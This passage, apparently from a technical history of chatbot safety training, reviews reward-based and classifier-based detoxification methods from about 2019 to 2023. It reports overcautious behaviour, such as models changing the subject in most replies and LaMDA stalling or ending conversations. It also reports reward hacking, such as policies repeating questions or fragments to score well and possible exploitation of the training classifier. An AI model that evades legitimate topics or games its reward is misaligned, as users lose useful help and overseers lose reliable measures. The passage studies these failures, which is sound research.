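REINFORCE needs fresh samples from the current policy, which a log cannot supply. Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning, which can learn from other models' conversations. A network estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of writing token $a$ after text $s$, and training moves each estimate toward

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a').$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.5$ is the discount factor for future rewards. Because each token's target includes the estimate for the next token, the reward for a user's laugh also contributes to the estimates for the words that came before it.

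Taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to select the token whose value the network overestimates most. Suppose every next token is worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate averages 0.14 among eight options, as in a simple game, and about 0.4 among 20,000. The update counts this error as reward and passes it back to earlier tokens.

A policy that talks to people can correct an overestimate of a token's value, because it writes the token, gets a poor response and lowers the estimate. Offline training provides no new responses to correct the error. The log also rarely contains more than one next token for a given point in a conversation, so the network has to extrapolate the values of the other 19,999.

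Jaques and colleagues used three remedies. They ran the network five times with different parts switched off at random and took the lowest estimate, which penalises values with uncertain estimates. They also halved the reward and subtracted a KL penalty toward the pretrained model at each token, as in OpenAI's experiment. The KL penalty keeps the policy on probable tokens, which the log is more likely to cover, but it doesn't directly correct the inflated estimates.

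The last remedy, $\Psi$-learning, replaces the maximum with $\log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}$. Since $\Psi$ includes the logarithm of the token's probability under the pretrained model, each token's term in the sum is proportional to that probability. If the network overrates a one-in-a-million token by 5, that token adds only about 0.00015 to the sum.

Without these remedies, Q-learning exploited the question reward much as word-level REINFORCE had. The policy wrote only questions and filled every sentence to the maximum length with phrases like "where did you say to me?" The models with a KL term wrote plausible but effusive small talk.

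### Higher rewards and lower ratings

In 2020, 80 Mechanical Turk workers gave 600 ratings after at least six turns with each bot. They rated empathy as well as the four earlier qualities (with contingency now also called relatedness), so the sum runs from 5 to 35. The table shows averages over 40 ratings with 95% margins. The last column is a standardised score for users' positive reactions to each bot.

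| Model | Quality | Diversity | Sum of five ratings | Reward from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained VHRED | 2.65 | 4.05 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning | 1.30 | 1.15 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with KL term | 2.23 | 2.65 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.10 |
| $\Psi$-learning with KL term | 1.98 | 2.30 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.25 |

The KL term recovered about half of the ratings drop from Q-learning. The pretrained model was still rated higher than every model trained with reinforcement learning, even though the KL-trained models drew more positive sentiment and laughter from users. Of the rated qualities, diversity fell most. Jaques and colleagues suspected that the conversation log was too small and that the policies had settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards there.

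The 2019 experiment, which used a larger VHRED and collected 718 ratings from 90 people, had the same outcome. The originally published ratings covered only the models trained by reinforcement learning, and $\Psi$-learning with the KL term did best. When Jaques and colleagues reprinted the ratings in 2020, they added the pretrained model, which scored 18.59, compared with 14.67 for $\Psi$-learning.

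The bot trained only on the sentiment of its own replies, with the KL term in place, scored 1.88 for diversity and had the lowest overall rating of the eight single-reward bots. The group had some reason to expect better, because *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019) had reported a correlation above 0.7 between human ratings of dialogue models and a mixture of automatic scores such as sentiment and coherence. But a score that ranks existing models well can stop doing so once models are trained to maximize it.

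Jaques and colleagues report no change in toxicity for their trained models, but they noticed that the bots' language had become more polite, cheerful and supportive. They then wrote lists of phrases to measure this.

### Choosing the weights

Combining rewards makes the simplest exploits less effective. A bot that repeats one question still gets the question reward, but it scores worse on repetition, which has twice the weight in Saleh and colleagues' formula. Their word-level model scored 3.67 for diversity with the combined reward and 2.45 with the question reward alone, although the two figures come from different studies.

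Combining rewards doesn't reliably produce a better chatbot. With the smaller VHRED, the $\Psi$-learning model trained on all eight rewards had a lower overall rating than any model trained on just one. The highest-rated single-reward model, at 15.48, was trained only to avoid repetition. With the larger VHRED, the model trained on all eight rewards came third, behind the model trained only on user sentiment and narrowly behind the one trained only on the bot's questions.

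The weights are also hard to interpret because Saleh and colleagues standardised each reward before adding them, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If 1% of replies score 0.9 for toxicity and the rest score 0.02, the standard deviation is about 0.09, and a toxic reply is about ten standard deviations above the mean. Even at a weight of 0.05, a toxic reply lowers the total reward by 0.5, as much as a reply that is one standard deviation worse than average on repetition. The penalty for each toxic reply grows as such replies become rarer, so it depends on the data as well as the chosen weight.

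Saleh and colleagues list their weights but do not explain how they chose them. Jaques and colleagues tried three sets, chatted with the resulting bots and kept the set they liked best. They chose among saved versions of each model the same way. Their reward therefore reflected the preferences of a few researchers, who adjusted its eight weights by hand. They acknowledged that what to optimise remained an open question, and added that some applications may need a bot to be polite and appropriate even if some users then enjoy the conversation less.

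## Safety classifiers in chatbot training without reinforcement learning, 2020–2022

In 2020, while researchers at Harvard and MIT were adding toxicity scores to rewards, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook compared several ways to use a classifier without reinforcement learning in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Their chatbots learned by next-token prediction, and they used the classifier only to select training text or filter replies before they reached the user. In 2022, Google used similar methods on a much larger model, LaMDA, and researchers at Meta (formerly Facebook) published two ways for models to learn directly from text labelled as bad.

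### One chatbot and two tests

Xu and colleagues started from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Facebook had pretrained it on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit and then fine-tuned it on friendlier conversations that crowdworkers had written.

For the safety test, crowdworkers chatted with six versions of the bot and tried to provoke offensive replies. Each model then wrote the next reply at a chosen point in 180 of these dialogues. Three people judged every reply, giving 540 judgments per model. With only 180 replies per model, the margin of error is about 7 points for a score near 55% and about 3 points for one near 95%.

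Xu and colleagues measured engagingness by having raters compare a conversation with the modified bot to one with the original and say which bot they would rather talk to at length. They do not say how many comparisons they collected, but a 60–40 split was statistically significant and a 55–45 split was not, which suggests between 100 and 400 for each pair of bots.

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies under provocation | Raters who preferred it to the original |
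|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | – |
| Classifier around the model | 87.2% | 45% |
| Classifier also trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% |
| Same, plus a classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% |
| Safe replies baked in by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 46% |
| Safe replies baked in from pretraining onward | 68.3% | 45% |

None of the preferences in the table differs significantly from 50%.

### A classifier around the model

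The basic classifier was a Transformer with 256 million parameters. It was trained on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments and 24,000 further examples, many of which people had written to fool an earlier classifier. It checked both the user's message and the model's draft reply. If it flagged either, the program discarded the draft and instead proposed one of 1,087 harmless topics, such as paddleboarding.

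This raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 87.2%. To catch subtler cases, Xu and colleagues collected 5,784 dialogues in which people tried to provoke a bot, and trained a larger classifier on these as well. On held-out dialogues of this kind, its F1 score for offensive messages (which combines the share of them it caught with the share of its flags that were correct) was 81, against about 61 for the classifiers without this training. The safety test came from the same data collection, so it probably makes this version look safer than it is. When a user asked the bot about its least favourite country, it still replied that it lived in the U.S. and hated it there.

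The added topic classifier covered politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex or dating. Used alone, it made the bot change the subject in 8.0% of its replies during friendly conversation, and only 37% of raters preferred that bot to the original, a significant loss. Adding it to the best safety classifier caused no measurable loss, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why.

Another practical weakness of a classifier outside the model is that anyone who downloads the chatbot can remove it. The remaining recipes are therefore meant to change the model itself.

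### Filtered data and control tokens

Xu and colleagues tested these two methods mostly on models with 400 million parameters, because pretraining the large model repeatedly was too expensive. They had each model reply to 2,000 excerpts from Reddit and counted how many replies an older classifier flagged.

Two filters were tested on the pretraining data. One removed every example in which the classifier flagged the reply or the conversation before it, leaving 70% of the data. The other removed everything by authors with more than 12% of their posts flagged, leaving 30%. The first filter worked better despite removing less. The classifier flagged 5.8% of the resulting model's replies, compared with 11.1% for the author filter and 15.9% with no filter. This suggests that much of the abuse came from authors below the 12% threshold.

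Filtering abusive language out of a chatbot's training data has a drawback, because users will still send the chatbot abusive messages. Xu and colleagues note that their models often copy the input, so a model trained without examples of how to answer an insult may repeat it.

Control tokens keep the abuse in the training data but mark it. The classifier labels each target reply, and a program adds a "safe" or "unsafe" token to the conversation that precedes it. When people use the chatbot, the program always supplies the "safe" token. With this token, the classifier flagged 6.1% of the replies to Reddit excerpts. With the "unsafe" token it flagged 74.4%, so the model had clearly learned the distinction, and whoever controls the token can also ask for abuse. (Korbak and colleagues later tested such tokens in pretraining on web text.)

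Adding the tokens only during fine-tuning of the large BlenderBot had a much smaller effect, a drop from 10.0% to 8.0%. The fine-tuning conversations were already mild, so they probably contained too few unsafe examples for the model to learn from.

Style tokens did even better on the automatic test, where a "calm" token reduced flagged replies to 3.8%. But in the human test with provocations, where a calm reply could still agree with an offensive message, 60.0% of the calm model's replies were acceptable, compared with 62.2% without the token.

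Banning listed offensive words helped little. The share of the large BlenderBot's replies that were flagged fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another, because the model could still write offensive sentences with permitted words.

### Baking in safe replies

"Baking in" gives the model an example of what to do when a conversation turns nasty. The procedure has three steps:

1. The classifier checks the last message and the target reply in each training example.
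2. If it flags either, a program replaces the target with a safe one. In one example a user writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original answer is "I accept that I hate you too." The new target suggests talking about Party City, a chain of shops.
3. The model trains on the edited data by ordinary next-token prediction, with a chosen weight on the edited examples.

The fine-tuned model needs no classifier after training. It gave acceptable replies to 75.6% of the provocations, compared with 55.0% for the original and the 87.2% that Xu and colleagues got by leaving the same classifier in place. A version that used a bland apology instead of a new topic was less engaging, and only 40% of raters preferred it to the original.

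Giving edited examples more weight made the model more evasive. When the safe reply was an apology, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the share of apologies among replies to Reddit excerpts from 17% to 83%, while the share flagged by the classifier fell from 4.5% to 0.4%. The version trained to change the subject from pretraining onward did so for 97% of the excerpts, although the classifier flagged only 16.5% of the replies that people had written to them.

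Engagingness ratings could not reflect this because they came from friendly conversations, in which the baked-in models almost never changed the subject. A user who raised a difficult but legitimate topic might have had a very different experience. The model that constantly evaded Reddit users still gave unacceptable replies almost a third of the time when skillfully provoked.

Fine-tuning could also easily undo this behavior. In a smaller baked-in model, fine-tuning on friendly conversations raised the share of flagged replies from 0.05% to 13.2%. Mixing enough changes of subject into the fine-tuning data lowered it to 0.2%.

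### LaMDA's scores for its own replies

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) used one model as both chatbot and classifier. The largest version had 137 billion parameters. To collect safety labels, crowdworkers held 8,000 dialogues with LaMDA, some ordinary, some on sensitive topics and some meant to provoke it. Three other workers then checked each of its replies against a list of safety rules. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of the three found no violation. Besides toxicity, the rules covered medical and financial advice, stereotypes and harmful misinformation.

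The team turned each label into a piece of text consisting of the conversation, the reply, the name of a quality such as "unsafe", and a rating of 0 or 1. Training applied the loss only to the rating, so the model learned to predict the rating as it would any other token. The model can therefore score a reply it has just written by processing only a few extra tokens.

In use, LaMDA writes several candidate replies and a program drops those whose predicted safety is below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

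$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

Suppose a vague reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of being sensible, specific and interesting, and a more detailed one has 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With sensibleness given triple weight, the vague reply scores 3.0 and the detailed one 3.3, so LaMDA sends the detailed one. Scoring specificity gives the system some protection against evasiveness. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that a bot that answered only "I don't know" or "Ok" had scored 70% for sensibleness in earlier research, but such answers score nothing for specificity.

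The team also used the scores to filter training data. It scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining set, kept the best 800,000, and fine-tuned the model to write replies like them.

The safety test used 1,458 turns held out from the provocation dialogues. Three raters judged each reply, giving 4,374 sets of judgments per model. Five raters judged quality on a separate set of 1,477 dialogues.

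| Model | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 137 billion parameters | 88.0% | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned for quality and safety | 94.6% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |
| Final LaMDA, which can also look up facts | 95.2% | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

Fine-tuning LaMDA cut unsafe replies by more than half and also improved quality. Increasing the model's size alone improved safety much less. The pretrained model with 2 billion parameters already scored 84.8% on safety, and fine-tuning raised this to 93.8%, above the untuned model nearly 70 times as large. Thoppilan and colleagues tested the output filter and the filtered training data together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They also mention evasive behaviour that the averages do not show, such as LaMDA repeatedly promising to answer a question later or trying to end the conversation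 early.

### DIRECTOR, a classifier inside the language model

Next-token prediction can only make text more likely, so it can't directly teach a model from examples of what not to write. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) added a second output layer to a chatbot to learn from such examples. For each possible next token, the new layer estimates the probability that the reply will still be safe with that token added. The two layers share the rest of the network, and training alternates between ordinary text and labelled text to lower the joint loss $L_{\text{LM}} + \gamma L_{\text{class}}$.

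To write a reply, the program combines the two outputs:

$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{safe}}(x_t)^{\gamma},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight $\gamma$ can differ between training and use, and the best safety model had 0.2 in training and 5 in use. Suppose the language model gives "you" 60% and "sorry" 40%, and the classifier layer rates them 0.5 and 0.9 for safety. With $\gamma$ at 5, "you" drops to about 7%.

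As with Q-learning on logged conversations, the data contain only one next token at each position, so the thousands of other possible tokens have no label. Arora and colleagues added a term that pulls the classifier's estimates for unlabelled tokens toward 0.5, which is neither safe nor unsafe.

The experiments used a BlenderBot model with 400 million parameters to reply to toxic comments from Wikipedia. A separate classifier judged 60.7% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 90.3% of DIRECTOR's and 93.3% of DIRECTOR's with the extra term. Word overlap with human replies in friendly conversations stayed about the same. Choosing the safest of the original model's finished candidate replies raised its share only to 74.6%, even though the selection used the same classifier as the test. In many cases, probably none of the candidates was safe.

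Human raters judged fewer replies safe than the evaluation classifier did. In a check of 150 samples, they rated 107 of DIRECTOR's replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of the original model's (36%). The classifier was trained on the same safety datasets as DIRECTOR, which may partly explain its higher safety ratings. The improvement is still large on either measure. The raters preferred DIRECTOR's reply 67 times and the original model's 17 times, with 66 ties.

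Arora and colleagues noticed that DIRECTOR's replies could be generic or less relevant, though they thought such replies might be a good way to handle abuse. In one example, a user wrote that he was giving up editing Wikipedia and that an administrator did not deserve the job. DIRECTOR generated a reply thanking him for the offer and saying it had no time for that.

### The CRINGE loss

Adolphs and colleagues, in *The CRINGE Loss* (2022), changed the loss instead of the architecture. Good examples train the model in the usual way. For each token of a bad example, training samples an alternative from the tokens that the model itself currently finds most likely, and adds the loss

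$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}},$$

where $s^-$ is the model's raw score for the bad token and $s^+$ its score for the alternative. If the scores are 3 and 2, the loss is 1.31. Once the bad token's score has fallen to 0, the loss is only 0.13 and there is little left to push against. The alternative gives the model somewhere to move the probability. Unlikelihood training, an older method, only lowers the bad token's probability and leaves open what should replace it.

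The full method repeats this training in rounds. In each round, the model writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the labeled replies join the training data for the next round. Adolphs and colleagues report that the method outperformed several baselines at generating safe replies.

Sample replies from the CRINGE models suggest that CRINGE training could also make a chatbot generic. In one conversation, where the original chatbot said it liked going to casinos, the CRINGE models answered "That's a good way to look at it!" and asked about the user's free time. That reply would fit almost any conversation, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

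### Stability, and dependence on examples

None of these papers describes a collapse like the single repeated sentence in OpenAI's sentiment experiment or the repeated question in the dialogue models. A filter is much safer because it raises the probability of any reply far less. If it accepts a share $q$ of a model's replies, each accepted reply becomes $1/q$ times as likely. 88% of the pretrained LaMDA's replies were safe, so a perfect filter would make a safe reply 1.14 times as likely, compared with a factor of about 3,000 for a typical continuation in OpenAI's experiment. Nonsense that the classifier wrongly accepts therefore stays about as rare after filtering as before.

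This limit doesn't apply to every method here. DIRECTOR adjusts the probabilities at every token, and with $\gamma$ at 5 the shifts can add up over a reply. CRINGE's rounds reintroduce some trial and error, since the model learns from classifier scores for its own new replies. The baked-in models could also fail badly by overusing a reply that people had written for them, but the developers could correct this by changing the reply's weight.

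Training without reinforcement learning is more stable, but the model learns only from examples that people have collected. In the Facebook experiments and LaMDA, people held thousands of dialogues looking for ways to make the bots misbehave. Thoppilan and colleagues found that most participants discovered common problems but not rare ones. Reinforcement learning can search for new replies automatically, as it later did in training DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow with rewards learned from human judgments, but it can just as readily find replies that exploit errors in the reward score.

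## Policy-gradient detoxification of GPT-2, 2020–2023

With a policy gradient, a model learns from its own continuations instead of from examples that people have collected. Between 2020 and 2023, three groups used roughly this method to train GPT-2 against toxicity or similar scores. All three reported large drops in toxicity, but only one asked people to check the results.

### A reward from a children's comic strip

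In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020), researchers at Georgia Tech took their reward from a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an educational comic strip. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always does the right thing, so each sentence about them can be labeled by which character it describes. The classifier was built on BERT, a Transformer that encodes text rather than generating it.

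Peng and colleagues' classifier detects non-normative text, a broader category than toxic text that covers any description of behaviour that violates social norms. A politely worded account of a theft counts, as does an insult. One sentence labelled non-normative describes a man who "considers himself morally superior to his family because he is wealthy".

The team tested the method on three collections of stories: science-fiction plot summaries, plot outlines from the book *Plotto*, and ROCStories, a set of five-sentence stories about everyday life. The comic-strip classifier needed some further training for the science fiction and *Plotto*. It transferred badly to ROCStories, so the team collected new labels and trained a separate classifier.

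### The update rule

Peng and colleagues first trained the smallest GPT-2 on each collection in the ordinary way, so that it wrote similar text. The model then read a sentence from the collection and wrote up to 60 tokens, which a program cut off at the first punctuation mark. The classifier gave the new sentence $s$ a label $C(s)$, which was 1 if it was acceptable and 0 if not. The loss was

$$L(s) = \bar{\ell}(s)\,\big[1 + \rho\,\beta\,(1 - C(s))\big],$$

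where $\bar{\ell}(s)$ is the average cross-entropy per word, $\rho$ sets the strength of the punishment, and $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 with each iteration. If the average word loss is 3, $\rho$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, an acceptable sentence has a loss of 3 and an unacceptable one has a loss of 9.

Peng and colleagues call this a policy gradient, but a standard policy gradient makes a sample less likely when its reward falls below the baseline. Here the multiplier is always positive, so the effect depends on which words the cross-entropy treats as correct. Peng and colleagues call them only "ground truth", which could mean the words of the generated sentence or the words that actually come next in the collection. If they are the generated words, lowering the loss makes the sentence more likely, and a bad sentence is weighted three times as heavily as a good one. If they are the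 words from the collection, a bad sentence leads to a larger step toward human text. Because of this ambiguity, the measured results are better evidence for the method than the formula is.

Peng and colleagues used no KL penalty and relied on the word loss to keep the text coherent. They reused the same input sentences in every round and trained only one of GPT-2's 12 attention heads (the parts of the network that combine information from different positions in the text).

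### Smaller gains in human judgments

Peng and colleagues also tried the method with a classifier trained on toxic comments from a Jigsaw competition. They started from two versions of GPT-2, one trained only on toxic comments and the other on an equal mix of toxic and harmless ones. For every experiment, at least three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each generated sentence, and the majority decided its label. The table gives the percentage of sentences with the unwanted quality before and after training.

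| Starting text | According to the classifier | According to people | Perplexity | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 64.2 → 26.4 | 58.5 → 22.6 | 81.1 → 83.0 | 50 |
| *Plotto* | 81.3 → 59.2 | 72.9 → 53.1 | 34.3 → 32.3 | 50 |
| Science fiction | 35.1 → 15.8 | 26.6 → 18.3 | 23.9 → 24.5 | 300 |
| Toxic comments only | 59.0 → 27.8 | 57.0 → 30.7 | 54.8 → 62.3 | 200 |
| Half toxic comments | 37.9 → 24.8 | 33.0 → 28.8 | 50.5 → 60.1 | 200 |

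In the human judgments, non-normative text fell by 61% for ROCStories, 31% for science fiction and 27% for *Plotto*. The ROCStories reduction came from the classifier with new labels, not from the comic strip.

The classifier and the human judges agreed closely on ROCStories and *Plotto*, but the classifier measured larger drops than the judges did in the other experiments. For science fiction, the drop was 55% by the classifier and 31% by the judges. For the model trained on half toxic comments, it was 35% by the classifier and 13% by the judges, whose ratings differed by only 4 points, which could easily be chance with 200 sentences per model. These gaps would be expected if the model had partly learned to score well on its own classifier. Perplexity also rose by 14% and 19% in the two toxicity experiments, while it barely changed for the stories.

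Peng and colleagues also compared labels for social norms with labels for sentiment, which OpenAI had used as a reward in 2019. On 600 science-fiction sentences, half of them written by GPT-2, the labels matched only 53% of the time. They can differ because a sentence can be happy while describing bad behaviour, or the reverse.

### A classifier with six tasks

Faal and colleagues, at Concordia University in Montreal, used a setup much closer to OpenAI's. Their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, trains the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty. They were mainly concerned about classifiers' bias against sentences that mention certain groups, because a policy trained on a biased classifier could learn to avoid mentioning those groups at all.

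They tried to prevent this by training the reward model, a BERT network with 110 million parameters, on six tasks at once. One task was to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and another was to recognise six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults. The other four were to identify any gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation that a comment mentioned. Each task had its own output layer, and all six shared the rest of the network. To do well on every task, the network had to distinguish a comment that mentions Muslims from one that attacks them.

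Training ran for two epochs (passes through the data) on the five harder tasks, then for three more with the simple toxic-or-harmless task added. Only the output for that last task served as the reward, which was positive for harmless text and negative for toxic text.

Trained on toxicity alone, the classifier caught 71% of toxic comments, and 83% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Training on all six tasks raised these figures to 90% and 89%. Faal and colleagues did not train a second policy using the toxicity-only classifier, so it is unknown how much the extra tasks improved the language model.

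### The greedy baseline and the 18-nat target

The baseline in Reinforce-Detoxify is the reward of a "greedy" continuation, which the policy writes by always choosing the most likely token:

$$A = R(\text{sampled text}) - R(\text{greedy text}).$$

If a sampled continuation gets a reward of 0.5, its advantage depends on the reward of the greedy continuation, which serves as the baseline. After an abusive prompt, the greedy continuation might be abusive too and get −1.0, so the sample has an advantage of +1.5 and training makes it more likely. After a friendly prompt, the greedy continuation might get 2.0, and the same sample reward would give an advantage of −1.5. The baseline therefore adjusts to the difficulty of the prompt. It also avoids training a second network to predict rewards, but requires generating an extra continuation.

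Faal and colleagues set the KL target at 18 nats and adjusted $\beta$ during training with nearly the same controller as OpenAI. This target let the policy move far from the original GPT-2, since 18 nats over 20 tokens is 0.9 nats per token, compared with about 0.33 in OpenAI's runs with a target of 8 nats over 24 tokens. At a KL divergence of 18 nats, a typical continuation sampled from the policy is about 66 million times as probable under the policy as under the original GPT-2 ($e^{18} \approx 6.6 \times 10^7$).

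### Toxicity after Reinforce-Detoxify

Faal and colleagues tested each model on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each model generated 20 continuations per prompt, which Perspective scored.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.642 | 0.357 | 0.700 | 0.234 |
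| DAPT | 0.487 | 0.287 | 0.454 | 0.139 |
| PPLM | 0.606 | 0.426 | 0.657 | 0.337 |
| DExperts | 0.684 | 0.343 | 0.668 | 0.216 |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.040 | 0.005 |

The untreated GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for about 1,400 of the 2,000 toxic prompts, while the trained policy did so for 80.

The comparison with the other methods is less convincing. DExperts had a higher expected maximum toxicity than plain GPT-2 on toxic prompts, and PPLM was worse than plain GPT-2 on both measures for non-toxic prompts. Both methods are designed to reduce toxicity, so Faal and colleagues may not have found good settings for them. The drop from plain GPT-2's scores doesn't depend on these baselines.

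Testing with Perspective was a better check than reusing the reward model, but not a fully independent one, because both classifiers learned Jigsaw's definition of toxicity from ratings of online comments. Faal and colleagues report no human ratings of the generated text.

### Prompts about identity groups

Faal and colleagues then used prompts from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different genders, races and religions.

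| Subject of the prompt | Toxicity probability, GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, trained | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, DAPT | Perplexity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.525 | 0.022 | 71.2 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Men | 0.434 | 0.020 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 0.374 | 0.018 | 83.6 | 87.4 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 0.447 | 0.018 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 0.375 | 0.034 | 81.4 | 87.9 | 78.7 |
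| Latino Americans | 0.430 | 0.020 | 81.1 | 90.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 0.453 | 0.020 | 71.2 | 77.3 | 95.1 |

Training steeply reduced toxicity for every group and nearly closed most of the gaps between groups. Prompts about women had been 9 percentage points more likely than prompts about men to lead GPT-2 to a toxic continuation, and training cut the difference to 0.2 points. Prompts about Asian Americans went from being among the least likely to lead to toxic continuations to being the most likely, though their rate also fell steeply.

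GPT-2's toxicity probabilities here are far above the 0.234 it had on ordinary non-toxic prompts. Faal and colleagues attribute this to the language model's bias, but part of the gap may come from Perspective's bias against text that names such groups.

Perplexity stayed close to GPT-2's for most subjects but rose by a third for religion, from 71.2 to 95.1. Faal and colleagues take this to mean that the continuations no longer resembled ordinary text, but they don't suggest a cause. The size of the rise is a little doubtful because they give GPT-2's perplexity as 71.18 for both religion and women, which could be a copying error. However, DAPT scored 77.3 on the same religious prompts, so the trained policy's perplexity was also high compared with DAPT's. Faal and colleagues write that their method had better perplexity than DAPT for all identities, but their figures show it was worse for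 religion and slightly worse for men.

These measures also do not show whether the model could still write about minorities, which was Faal and colleagues' original concern. A policy that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned a minority could score well on both toxicity and perplexity, and the researchers did not count how often the continuations stayed on the subject.

### Training without the KL penalty

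Faal and colleagues repeated the training without the KL penalty and published one continuation for each of five prompts. Three end by repeating a word fragment ("cour cour cour", "prec prec prec" and "Recomm Recomm Recomm"). A fourth repeats the phrase "with the relationship", and the last keeps returning to "the situation" without completing an idea. None of this is rude, so it would have drawn little penalty from the classifier. Before the repetition begins, the text often sounds official, with phrases such as "the government said today".

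The five samples are the paper's only evidence on this point. Faal and colleagues did not report how often the repetition occurred, or the toxicity and perplexity of the policy that produced it, so readers cannot tell whether the samples are typical. The samples are believable mainly because OpenAI's policy had also collapsed into repeated words when trained without a penalty.

With the penalty, the policy completed the same prompts with grammatical or nearly grammatical sentences, but the penalty evidently didn't stop it from learning an upbeat, corporate tone. After "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being", the policy wrote "advisor, guiding the team, and responsible for the team's budget." It described a woman as full "of enthusiasm and constructive interest", where the original GPT-2 had written "of emotional turmoil".

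### A reward for every sentence

Lu and colleagues used PPO in 2022 as a baseline for Quark, their own detoxification method. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also used PPO, but examined how much it helps if the reward indicates which sentence was toxic.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with up to 48 tokens. Perspective supplied the reward in two versions. In the first, a finished text $y$ earned a single reward of $1 - P(y)$ at its last token, where $P$ is the Perspective score. In the second, Perspective scored the text again after each sentence, and sentence $j$ earned the resulting change:

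$$r_j = P(y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_1, \ldots, y_j).$$

Sentences that made the text more toxic received a negative reward, and those that made it less toxic received a positive one. Both versions also included a KL penalty at every token.

In this invented example, the score before the first sentence is 0.

| Sentence | Score of the text so far | Reward for the sentence | Sentence rewards from here to the end | Single reward still to come |
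|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bus was late again. | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| The driver is an idiot. | 0.60 | −0.55 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| I got home at seven. | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0.55 |

With the single reward, all three sentences receive the same 0.55. If texts written after this prompt usually receive 0.85, training will make the whole text less likely, including the harmless remark about getting home. With sentence rewards, the insult receives the large negative reward, and the last sentence is no longer penalized for it. The first sentence is still partly penalized because it came before the insult. PPO reduces this penalty with a second network that estimates future reward at each token and can detect the drop in expected reward where the insult occurs.

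Both versions give the highest total reward to the same finished texts. The sentence rewards add up to the starting score minus $P(y)$, because the intermediate scores cancel. In the example, the total is −0.45, which is 1 less than the single reward of 0.55, and this difference is the same for every text that starts from a score of 0. Sentence rewards change only how quickly training can trace a bad score to its cause.

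Both versions also reward the model for diluting an insult in a longer text. The last sentence in the example receives +0.15 only for this reason. The single reward also increases with dilution, but less visibly. A limit of 48 tokens leaves little room to exploit this loophole.

### Lower toxicity with nearly the same fluency

Wu and colleagues generated four continuations per test prompt with each model and averaged the highest toxicity score from each set of four. They used GPT-2 XL to measure the perplexity of the generated text. The figures for all systems are averages over three runs.

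| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 | 0.938 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 | 0.932 |
| PPO, one reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

The toxicity scores are lower than those of Faal and colleagues partly because each is the highest of four scores instead of twenty. In the table, the single reward cut toxicity by 32% and sentence rewards cut it by 58%. Sentence rewards also barely changed perplexity, possibly because penalizing specific sentences lets the policy drop abusive ones without changing as much of its other writing. DExperts reduced toxicity by 29% here, which adds to the doubts about its poor result in the earlier comparison.

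Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps with sentence rewards. Wu and colleagues show this with development-set curves but don't give the number of steps needed to reach a particular score. However, sentence rewards require more scoring, because a three-sentence text needs three Perspective scores instead of one.

This experiment used Perspective both to reward the policy and to test it, so the policy may have learned some of Perspective's errors. Wu and colleagues asked people to judge their models on a separate question-answering task, but not on detoxification. The "human feedback" in the detoxification experiment was the earlier comment ratings used to train Perspective, and nobody rated GPT-2's own text for training.

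### Toxicity scores as rewards since 2024

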